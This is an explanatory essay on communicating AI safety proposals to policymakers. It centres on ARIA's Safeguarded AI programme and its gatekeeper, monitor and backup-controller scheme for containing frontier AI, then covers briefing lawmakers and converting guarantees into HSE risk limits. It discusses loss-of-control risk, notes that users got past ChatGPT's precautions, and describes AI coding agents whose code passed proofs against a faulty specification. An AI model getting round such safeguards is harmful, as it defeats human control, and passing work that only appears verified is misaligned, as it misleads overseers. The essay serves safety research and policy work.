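# Communicating AI Safety Proposals to Policymakers, Regulators and the Public

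## What is being proposed, and who has to be convinced

AI safety proposals are plans to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or through a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Many come from engineers and mathematicians, who might propose a testing method, a component that blocks dangerous actions, or a proof about a piece of software. They rarely have the power to put their ideas into use. Legislators and regulators write the rules, companies and public bodies run the hospitals and electricity grids, and voters can put pressure on all of them. Communicating a proposal means helping these groups understand it well enough to decide on it. One difficulty is that safety engineers usually make conditional claims ("this is safe provided that..."), and the condition is often lost between the research paper and the headline.

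Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, is a good case to follow. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds long-shot research, began it in 2024. The programme's public page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. Its first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, wanted to gain the benefits of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) in places where a mistake could hurt people. He proposed letting AI act there only when a mathematical model of its surroundings shows that the action is safe enough.

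### How the gatekeeper works

Consider a large battery beside a substation in a town with many solar roofs. The battery and the figures given for it below are imaginary. Every five minutes, its controller must charge it, discharge it or wait. In a January 2025 Future of Life Institute interview, *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple named timing a battery by solar and demand forecasts as a typical use. An AI controller might well do this more cheaply than fixed rules, but it might also overheat the battery or overload the street's cables in unusual conditions.

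The usual way to find out whether an AI system is safe is to test it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, objects that testing can prove a fault exists but gives little confidence about conditions nobody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. Evaluators examined it for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. The paper's alternative starts from an explicit description of the world.

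With AI assistance, experts write a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system that the AI acts on. For the battery, it would include equations for how charge and temperature respond to current, and for how the voltage on the street responds to the battery and the houses. Nobody can predict exactly when people will put the kettle on, so the model can allow demand to take any value between two limits, and the proof must then hold for every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way in general, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and precise.

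The experts also write a specification, a precise statement of which outcomes count as acceptable. For the battery, the chance that it passes 60°C, or that the street's voltage leaves its permitted band, must stay below one in a million per day. A subtler example in Dalrymple's thesis caps the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

An AI then produces a controller and a proof certificate. The controller is typically a neural network whose inner workings nobody has to understand. The certificate is a mathematical object that a simple program can check to confirm that the controller meets the specification within the world model. Finding such a proof may take enormous computing effort, but checking it takes little. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that the checking program would be a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need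 to trust that code but not the AI that found the proof. In the fullest version of the scheme, which Dalrymple described in the interview, the powerful AI stays inside a sealed computer system, and only the finished, special-purpose controller comes out.

Once the battery is running, a gatekeeper checks the controller's proposed actions before they reach the hardware. Suppose the controller proposes to discharge at full power. The gatekeeper uses the world model to calculate the chance that this would put the battery in a state from which nothing could safely bring it back. If the chance is low enough, the discharge goes ahead. Otherwise, the gatekeeper blocks it and hands over to a backup controller, a much smaller program that earns no money and only keeps the battery within its limits.

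The argument uses mathematical induction. The battery starts in a recoverable state, and each permitted action leaves it, with high probability, in another one. So when the gatekeeper blocks an action, the battery is still in a state the backup can handle. Because the small chances of failure add up over the steps, the result is a quantitative safety guarantee, meaning a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, rather than a promise that harm is impossible.

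All of this depends on the world model's assumptions remaining true. If thirty households on the street buy electric cars, evening demand may go outside the range that the experts wrote down. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but it would no longer apply to the street. A monitor therefore compares incoming measurements with the model and triggers backup action when they diverge.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how an unreliable model weakens a guarantee. If a proof shows that a controller meets its specification over n steps, and the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, then the controller will meet the specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A day has 288 five-minute steps. If the battery's model has one chance in 10,000 of being wrong at each step, the formula gives about 97% for one day and about 42% for thirty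 days, even if the proof is perfect. These are lower bounds, and the true probabilities may be higher because a wrong model often does no harm. But they show how quickly a small doubt about the model can undermine a one-in-a-million result.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still convince others that the world model matches the real world. It suggests the time might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing, which has hidden assumptions of its own, but it doesn't give grounds for confidence in the model.

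How much this matters depends on the application. Physics and long measurement constrain a battery quite tightly, but nothing comparable constrains a chatbot that will answer any question. Dalrymple told his interviewer that the programme would not produce such a chatbot. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, describes formal verification as giving a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but adds that existing methods could not yet support strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

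### From a consensus on gatekeepers to verified software

The 2024 thesis had a political aim as well as a technical one. Dalrymple hoped to build a worldwide scientific consensus that people could restrict frontier AI to use inside systems with quantitative guarantees, that doing so could make the world safe enough against rogue AI within 15 years, and that it would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. He argued that if governments and companies believed this, holding back would become rational for each of them as long as the others held back too.

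He put numbers on the beliefs. In his simplified model of the strategic contest, the players currently think the safer path needs 30 years of research and offers 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI. A successful programme would change those estimates to 13 years and 6%. He assumed the true figures were 10 years and 20%, so the plan depended on changing minds but did not need anyone to become more optimistic than he thought the facts justified.

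Dalrymple built the programme around three doubts he expected: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that provably safe AI could not compete economically, and that nobody would use it even if it were competitive. He meant to answer each with a demonstration, ending with an organisation that kept a safeguarded system in real operation. By April 2025 the applications strand had nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

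AI then progressed faster than the schedule had assumed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview of 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. ARIA had been about to award £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning the scheme needed. Dalrymple now expected general AI progress to supply much of that ability anyway, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA stopped the selection and put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. He suggested a new showpiece, a formally verified firewall for the internet links that now connect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

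ARIA later dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems such as grids and moved that strand to cybersecurity. The original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general chat interface. But by then companies were making high-risk AI openly available, which the programme's team had hoped would not happen. First-round projects were to run to their end. In spring 2026, Nora Ammann, who had helped shape the programme from the start, became its director (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026).

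In *Safeguarded AI*, the rewritten thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", so the programme would work on society's resilience instead. The new goal is easier to pursue alone, because a verified firewall, for example, protects a water company whether or not rival AI developers reach an agreement. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including work on AI agent containment and on the code used in millions of Android devices.

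The plans still include the gatekeeper. Ammann describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller as one thing that a team might build, and grid balancing remains on the list of possible domains. But ARIA called off the round that was to follow the preparatory work, so anyone who uses the battery example in late 2026 should say that it is a design.

One aim continued under both directors. Ammann calls it "discursive impact", by which she means deploying systems with quantitative guarantees to change what specialists in AI safety, engineering, governance and standards believe is achievable. She expects the effect to build slowly and last, because people attempt different things once they think more is possible.

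### Who can say yes, and to what

Ammann writes that a proof is "only worth as much as the set of parties willing to act ...". Those parties differ in what they want and what they can offer.

Rule-makers can turn a safeguard into a legal duty, accept it as evidence, pay for research, or do nothing. Britain offered examples of most of these in October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss-of-control risks, including a requirement to report serious incidents and near misses. He also said that Britain could build up its abilities in AI verification. Twelve days later the government promised another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges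 more funding to guard against AI risks*. These measures are useful, but a duty to report incidents does not require anyone to prove a controller safe before switching it on. Even with a flawless certificate, the battery will still run on the old rules unless a regulator accepts a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

The people who run a system decide whether a new tool is used on it. They also have much of the knowledge needed to build a world model, including details the mathematicians lack, such as which of a network company's cables runs hot in August. An operator can offer measurements, then a trial site, then control of the equipment, and can refuse at any of these stages by carrying on as before. Dalrymple conceded in 2024 that a system's safety does not matter unless the system is an acceptable substitute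 for the less safe alternatives. One of the teams he funded, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains while looking for applications worth building.

The public votes, objects to planning applications, and chooses whether to buy. In the battery's town, residents would also supply the solar power and live next to the battery. Their claim goes beyond consent, because a specification includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, treats writing a specification as a form of power, since the writer decides which actions a system may take. Ideally, Dalrymple and colleagues would have society choose the risk limits by collective deliberation. A limit of one in a million per day determines how much risk the neighbours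 bear, and a mathematician has no special authority to set it for them. Persuading the public therefore has to include a way for the public to change the proposal.

### Accuracy and persuasiveness

Persuasiveness is how much a message changes what a listener believes, supports or does. A message is accurate here if its sentences are true and it leaves the listener with true beliefs and the right degree of confidence in them.

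Suppose the battery's developer tells the town council, "We have mathematically proved that the chance of overheating is below one in a million per day." That may be true within the world model, but a councillor will very probably hear it as a fact about the battery. If the developer privately allows a one in 10,000 chance that the model is wrong at any step, the formula above supports only a lower bound of about 97% on the chance of getting through the day without overheating. A true statement would then have left the councillor far too confident. A better version, though longer and harder to fit in a headline, would be: "If the battery and the street behave as we assume, the chance is below one in a million. Here are the assumptions, and here is what happens if one of them fails."

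*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote together with machine-checked proofs. In one program, for an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, a routine packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The program passed every proof check and the standard tests for that version. Only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the fault. The specification was wrong, and the agent had proved that the code matched it. A developer could have truthfully announced that the code had passed every proof. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls the resulting mistake the "completeness illusion", in which a valid certificate leads people to expect safety even though the specification leaves out something important.

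Advocates can promote a proposal and still state the condition it depends on. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting teams to apply for funding, Ammann argues enthusiastically for verified software and also warns that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions. On the funding page for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA likewise asks applicants for proofs under clearly stated threat models and assumptions. But these readers are specialists who know what to do with such a warning, and a minister or a resident may not.

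In an interview that the Future of Life Institute published on 9 January 2025, the host, Gus Docker, worried that very few people would understand the proofs and that everyone else would have to trust those few. He asked whether anyone could explain the proofs without weakening them. Dalrymple answered that nobody would read them, since machines would do the checking. He said people must audit whether "the proofs are of the right theorem", meaning whether the proved statement covers the safety they care about in real life.

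He thought this task much easier, though not trivial. He imagined large teams signing off small pieces of a model, each with a plain explanation, much as big software companies review code. He also suggested having an AI search for outcomes that satisfy the specification but would distress a person. For the battery, the search might find a plan that keeps every temperature and voltage within limits by cutting off power to the same street each evening. People without mathematical training could see what is wrong with that plan and ask for another line in the specification.

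Docker then asked how to truthfully communicate the correct level of trust to government decision-makers. Auditing the theorem does not settle this, because a minister needs to know how confident to be as well as what the experts proved. Dalrymple said, "I don't have an answer on that," but pointed to the safety cases already used in nuclear power and aviation. He had begun working with the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) on what a safety case for Safeguarded AI would look like.

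## Finding who decides and what to ask of them

After reading the same safety case for the battery, a minister could propose a law on backup controllers, while a town council could refuse planning permission for this one site. Neither can "adopt Safeguarded AI", and an advocate who asks for that will probably get only a sympathetic hearing. So preparation starts with naming a single decision. The advocate then finds out who can make it, learns what the law requires and forbids that person to do, and writes a request that they could carry out.

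### From a concern to a clause

A good test of a decision is whether you could put a date on it. "Let the AI controller run this battery from 1 May, at no more than half power" passes, and the battery's owner can decide this, subject to its network connection agreement. "Require a backup controller on every such battery in the country" is not an owner's decision. Only a regulator with the power to set that condition could impose it, or new legislation if none has that power. A bill already in progress sometimes offers a quicker route, as it did for Britain's loss-of-control amendments.

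Outsiders easily miss the legal limits on an agency. After US advocates drafted a model AI bill, people kept asking them which department would run the new office. The advocates talked to staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that develops technical standards, and learned that it is not a regulator and did not want to enforce AI safety rules. They concluded that the Commerce Department would have to set up a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024. A literature review would probably not have helped, because academic papers seldom record what an agency is willing to do.

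Advocates with experience of Congress recommend that a request answer four questions: who must act, what they must do, who judges whether they have done it, and what happens if they have not. "The government should make sure that AI on the grid is safe" answers none of these. An imaginary clause for the battery might read:

> The operator of an AI-controlled battery of one megawatt or more must install a separate backup controller and switch to it whenever measured demand leaves the range stated in the safety case. The regulator must inspect the operator's switching records once a year. If the records show a failure to switch, the operator must run the battery on fixed rules until the regulator approves a return to AI control.

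An inspector can check whether someone has installed a device or switched to it, but not whether they have "prioritised safety". The one-megawatt threshold is also useful, even if it is wrong. If the owners of small community batteries object, the advocate can offer five megawatts and see whether they drop their opposition. If no threshold would satisfy them, their real objection is to something other than size.

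A clause can also protect accuracy. Here it makes the guarantee's condition about demand a duty with a penalty, so anyone who supports the whole proposal also supports the condition.

Politicians have little time to compare options or work out how a law would operate, so they can use a complete draft bill more easily than a paper that lists considerations. The draft doesn't need to be polished or long. In Washington, Congress's Office of Legislative Counsel tidies the wording of bills, and a useful bill may be only three pages. Researchers who would rather not write law can still be specific. A paper might propose, for example, that the Department of Energy hire three people to collect and analyse yearly reports on where certain named AI chips are. An official can estimate the cost of that proposal and argue with it, whereas a suggestion that the government could track advanced AI chips leaves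 nearly all the details to the reader.

The drawback is that a draft needs specific numbers, and there may not be enough evidence to choose them. For example, there is no engineering reason to choose exactly one megawatt. An advocate should say which figures come from analysis and which are opening offers, because a legislator will otherwise assume that an expert calculated them all.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

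In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes her work as a policy adviser at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules for the most advanced AI. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from across the parties, one at a time and usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, and about as many sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. The rest, just under a third, came from the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly. Another eight meetings were with staff only.

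García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of these people were only somewhat familiar with AI, and their experience rarely went beyond asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT for help with simple tasks like writing a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Some assumed that if an AI system behaves in a certain way, an engineer must have programmed it to. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any of its AI that posed unacceptable risks.

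She puts the lack of knowledge down mainly to a lack of staff. An MP typically has three to five, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. Hardly anyone in these offices can spend a week reading about AI, so a 45-minute briefing where a politician can ask "silly questions" is useful. This may be why cold emails worked better than she had expected. She had first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. She also wrote again, often several times, to those who had not replied, and nobody was angry and some thanked her.

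The briefings relied heavily on named authorities. If a campaigner says that AI poses an extinction risk, García Martínez expects the reply "How so?", and she thought an adviser at a campaign group lacked the standing to answer convincingly. (Whether advocates should mention extinction at all is disputed.) So she began with a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She then showed who had signed it, including the heads of the leading AI companies, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. Some politicians were visibly surprised that the people building the technology had signed. When others suspected the companies of hype, she answered that independent scientists had signed too, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions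 of dollars in equity to speak out.

This is a reasonable way to earn a hearing, but a list of signatures shows only that well-informed people are worried, and a listener may infer more. It doesn't show how likely they think the disaster is, and few of them have endorsed ControlAI's remedies by signing one sentence. The same care applies to the YouGov poll that ControlAI took to meetings, in which 87% of people in the UK supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. Most respondents were probably not thinking of a proof certificate, so the figure is weak evidence of support for Safeguarded AI.

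The final step was a clear request that the lawmakers publicly support ControlAI's campaign. One in three, or roughly two dozen, agreed. By doing so, they acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and called for targeted regulation of the most powerful systems.

The request suited the people who received it. A backbench MP or a member of the Senedd cannot create a national regulator, but either can sign a statement right away. García Martínez also posted the article on the forum LessWrong, as leticiagarcia (2025), and set out the group's full programme there in reply to a reader. It includes an independent regulator, a licence for training any model with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and a licence for large cloud computing providers, who would have to know who their customers are. The programme is specific enough to draft as legislation,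 but only a government with a majority could enact it. Support for the statement is therefore weak evidence of support for the licences.

Contrary to García Martínez's expectation, Labour and Conservative politicians reacted similarly on the whole. A politician's background, such as previous work on regulation or technical training, mattered more than their party. This is a good reason to read a politician's past speeches before a meeting.

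About two dozen lawmakers put their names to this strong wording, although people had told ControlAI at the start of the campaign that none ever would. The one-in-three figure doesn't show how many of them the briefings persuaded. ControlAI had no comparison group of similar politicians who received no briefing, so some supporters may have held these views already. Everyone counted had agreed to a meeting about AI risk, and those who ignored the emails might have been harder to convince. The results are also self-reported. Even if the briefings did change minds, each combined famous names, polls, press cuttings and a friendly conversation, so nobody can tell which of these was persuasive.

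A campaign could fix the largest of these problems with little extra work. If it can't meet all the politicians it wants to approach this spring, it can draw lots to decide whom to invite first, then count the signatures in both groups before inviting the rest.

### Whether officials respond to evidence

Research on serving officials has found that politicians do not simply ignore the evidence and decide by party and ideology. Some advocates believe they do, and so doubt that careful briefing is worth the trouble.

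Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed state and local policymakers across the United States to test how they responded to established expert findings on three policy debates. The party more likely to welcome the evidence varied between debates. Lee compared officials who had seen the findings with those who had not, and the same officials' answers at different points. In both comparisons, officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their side. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found the published study "nearly perfectly replicable". This is reassuring about the analysis but doesn't show how a new sample of officials would respond.

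Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, written by the researchers, describes a later experiment on the quality of evidence, run online with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Each official read either strong evidence (several studies with large samples) or weak evidence (one small study or an anecdote) on two of four policies. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely moved it. Ideology still had some influence, as conservatives found even strong evidence on cash assistance for people with low incomes less convincing. The researchers recruited from a database of more than 15,000 officials, so the 232 who took part may be unusually interested in research.

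Officials can tick a box in a survey without committing to anything, however. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) instead measured whether legislators cosponsored bills, which means publicly adding their names in support. Zelizer worked as an intern in a US state legislature, for a cross-party group of members interested in military veterans. For each of 76 legislators, he picked four of 16 pending veterans' bills at random, explained them in a private meeting, and left a short report on what each bill would change and cost. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. At four bills per meeting, that is about one extra cosponsorship for every five meetings.

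These figures also show why a comparison group matters. Judging by the bills Zelizer didn't explain, about six in ten of the signatures on the bills he did explain would have come anyway. Without that comparison, he might have credited his briefings with all of them. ControlAI has no equivalent figure to subtract from its one in three.

Information could reduce support as well. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer's briefings criticised. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote. About 93% of the legislators Zelizer had not briefed on the bill voted for it, but support was roughly 17 points lower among those he had briefed. If the briefings caused the difference, some legislators were still acting on an outdated criticism. This is only one bill, and Zelizer singled it out after the event, but it suggests that advocates who warn officials about a fault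 should also tell them when it is fixed.

The briefings worked best on legislators who already tended to back the same sponsor's other bills, so Zelizer concluded that evidence helped people act on their existing inclinations more than it converted opponents. He ran a second trial the next year and pooled the two to see whether the effect spread between colleagues who shared an office. A direct briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points. Having a briefed officemate raised it by 3.5 points, even for legislators who had not been briefed themselves. If it holds, this result would support García Martínez's approach, which is to try to end each meeting by asking which colleague might be interested. But in the first year's data alone the spread was zero, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

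*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether showing research to mayors changed what their governments did. The researchers worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, and 1,818 mayors took part. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session at a convention, where a presenter explained studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their town was sending such letters. In the comparison group 32% of towns were, and attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points. Because most of the invited mayors didn't attend, the invitation itself raised adoption by only about four points, which is still a large effect for a short talk.

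In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials to predict how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, then offered to sell them the result of a real study. Officials paid with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, giving up about $36 worth on average. Those who saw a result generally moved their predictions towards it, and moved them further when the study was large, though about a quarter did not change their predictions.

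The reminder letters are a favourable case because they are cheap and simple, and a mayor can order them without asking anyone. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether research would increase adoption as much for an expensive or difficult policy, and a mathematically verified gatekeeper for a power network is both. They also cannot rule out that mayors would have adopted the letters on a recommendation alone, without any studies. The mayors heard about something they could do when they got home, and this match between the evidence and the listener's powers is the part that carries over most easily to AI safety.

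### Who delivers the evidence

Zelizer was an insider, and the mayors heard from an organisation they belonged to. An AI safety advocate usually has neither connection. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested the effect of information from someone with a cause to promote. Their first experiment was Zelizer's second trial, in which some of the 81 legislators met a staff member and others met a citizen advocate with the same information. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned at the legislature. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list, but their support for the bills did not rise. The staff member's briefings raised support by about 4 points.

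The other three experiments took place in a different state, and each included about 200 legislators. Professional lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed one-page reports or economic forecasts about education funding and asked for a public message of support on Twitter. None of the three experiments found a detectable effect, and in the last one, no legislator in either group posted the message.

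Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and that non-partisan staff are more credible. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. In Zelizer's analysis of that year's data, once he adjusts for which bills and legislators the draw selected, the staff member's effect is 4.4 points with a standard error of 3.7, and the advocate's is 0.7 with a standard error of 3.6. (A standard error indicates how far chance alone would typically move an estimate.) The gap between the two effects could be due to chance. The four failures are more persuasive taken together, but they all concern bills at a late stage, when their content was largely settled. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is still deciding what a bill should contain.

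An advocate proposing a clause has reason to approach legislators early, before the wording is fixed. There is also reason to help the people legislators already trust, such as committee staff and parliamentary researchers, check the proposal and explain it themselves. The advocate loses some control, because a neutral researcher will include the objections. But legislators are then more likely to have the right degree of confidence in the proposal and, if Camp and colleagues are right about credibility, more likely to act.

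### Telling interest from politeness

A friendly meeting is weak evidence that a politician has been persuaded. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians and their staff are nearly always courteous, and that none of them will say "I think this is stupid." Politicians gain nothing by being rude to a visitor who may vote, or who may talk to people who do, and they can thank the visitor just as easily for a proposal they have already forgotten as for one they like. In the experiments by Camp and colleagues, the college lobbyists received several form letters that thanked them for sharing their views and praised education in general, but took no position on the funding. The experiments found no effect from the lobbyists' emails.

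A better sign is an action that uses up some of the politician's time or reputation. García Martínez looks for people who back the campaign publicly, introduce her to a colleague or offer to sponsor an event in Parliament. For the battery clause, an MP who asks for the text and sends back changes has done more than one who calls it fascinating, and a network company that hands over its cable measurements has done more still. These signs deserve different weights. Cosponsorship is a considered public act, but only six of the 16 bills in Zelizer's first trial reached a vote of the full chamber, and others probably failed because of their cost. Hjort and colleagues used the most demanding measure by checking whether a town was sending the letters more than a year later.

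García Martínez recommends trying out new arguments on politicians' staff first. She found that staff asked more questions than the politicians and were franker about what they had not understood.

Even an action that requires sacrifice shows only that a message persuaded someone. A councillor may vote for the battery because she believes mathematicians have proved it cannot overheat, and her vote would look the same as one from a colleague who understood the guarantee's conditions. García Martínez points out that politicians have to explain their support to other people in their own words. Asking the councillor to do this before the meeting ends would show whether she has understood. If she can say what happens when thirty households on the street buy electric cars, she probably understands what the guarantee covers.

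## Putting a safety guarantee into terms regulators use

A councillor can ask what happens when her neighbours buy electric cars, and judge the answer herself. A safety regulator also has to compare the guarantee with limits that apply to every operator. Most of these limits are yearly, while a proof certificate for an AI controller may cover a single step of its operation. Someone has to put both on the same timescale, and the conversion should account for the chance that the world model is wrong.

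### Tolerable risk

In British safety regulation, a tolerable risk is one that people put up with to gain a benefit, on the understanding that whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. The term comes from nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE later quoted his view that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

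HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives thresholds for an individual's yearly risk of death. HSE would normally rule out an activity, whatever its benefits, if the risk is above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It would not usually ask for more precautions if the risk is below 1 in a million for either group. Risks between these figures are tolerable only if the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

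The unit of time matters. The town battery's specification allows a one in a million chance per day of overheating or a voltage fault, which comes to as much as 1 in 2,700 over a year. HSE's "broadly acceptable" level is a one in a million chance of death per year. Few of these faults would kill anyone, so the battery doesn't necessarily break HSE's limit. But an official who missed the words "per day" would underestimate the allowed risk of a fault by a factor of 365.

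Barely meeting the limit is a weak result too. HSE points out that even dangerous industries keep risks far below it. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related jobs died at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. The public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million.

The ALARP test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. In most cases inspectors compare an operator's precautions with established good practice. If a new technology has no established practice, the operator has to argue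 from first principles, as the operator of an AI controller would probably have to do at first.

Governments sometimes regulate an activity even when the measured risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run adventure activities for young people, although the historical risk of death was low. HSE describes this as a response to society's expectations of people who look after children. An advocate who can show a very low yearly risk should still expect questions about who bears that risk and whether they had a choice.

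### Accidents that kill many people

The public and politicians respond differently to one accident that kills fifty people than to fifty accidents that kill one person each. HSE accounts for this with FN-curves, which plot how often accidents might kill N or more people. The permitted frequency falls as N rises. HSE fixes one point on the curve for a single major industrial site, where it considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers judged just tolerable after improvements.

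Analysts often extend the curve by assuming that an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. The limit for 100 or more deaths would then be 1 in 10,000 per year. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets the corresponding boundary ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000 per year, and includes deaths that radiation causes years later as well as immediate ones.

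A developer can sell the same AI controller to a thousand sites. If the sites fail independently, the accidents will be small and scattered. But if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption about demand, they could fail on the same cold evening. HSE's figure applies to one site or one company's activity, such as a pipeline, so it wouldn't account for simultaneous failures across sites. The developer should work out a separate figure for the whole fleet.

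### Adding up the ways to fail

Engineers usually get their yearly figures from a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the faults that could start an accident, then work out what would happen if each safeguard succeeded or failed. Suppose a battery's cooling fails once every ten years on average, the gatekeeper misses the rise in temperature 1 time in 100, and a separate cut-out switch fails 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a fire about once in a million years. Engineers do the same for every other sequence they can think of and add the results.

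Multiplying in this way assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the gatekeeper and the cut-out rely on the same thermometer, and that thermometer is faulty on 1 in 200 of these occasions, fires become 500 times as frequent, at about 1 in 2,000 per year, although neither safeguard has changed.

A proof certificate gives one number for this calculation, the limit on harm from the controller. Engineers still have to estimate how often thermometers fail and how often the world model is wrong. ONR's *Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide for inspectors, warns about operators who use a probabilistic assessment to justify doing nothing and don't mention its limitations.

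### From one step to one year

Imagine a larger battery site, where an AI controller makes a new charging plan every half-hour. Its certificate limits the chance of a fatal accident to one in a billion per step. To be cautious, assume that any such accident kills the neighbour who is most exposed. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so the yearly limit is:

$$17{,}520 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{57{,}000}$$

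This holds even if a bad step makes the next one more dangerous, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances. The result is well below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public.

But it applies only while the world model is right. Suppose the site's engineers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the model is wrong and nobody notices. The certificate gives no protection in that case, so the cautious assumption is that someone dies:

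$$\frac{1}{57{,}000} + \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{980}$$

The upper bound on total risk is now about ten times the limit for the public and slightly above the limit for workers. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model. If mathematicians made the proof a thousand times stronger, the bound would only fall from 1 in 980 to 1 in 1,000. To meet the public limit with the existing proof, the engineers would have to reduce the chance of an unnoticed model error to below about 1 in 12,000 per year.

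The engineers could instead make a model error less likely to kill someone. Suppose they add a cut-out with its own thermometer and a wall between the battery and the houses, so that an unnoticed error kills someone at most 1 time in 20. The total risk then falls to about 1 in 15,000, which is within the limit. The engineers would need evidence for the 1 in 20 figure, and the cut-out must not depend on the same world model.

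HSE's method also gives a rough value for these precautions. If we treat the two limits as estimates, the precautions prevent about 0.019 deaths over twenty years. At HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million for preventing a death, that is worth £19,000. Precautions that cost £30,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the ALARP test might still require them, because £30,000 may not be grossly disproportionate to that benefit. HSE sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit, but it expects operators to accept a higher ratio when the initial risk is larger.

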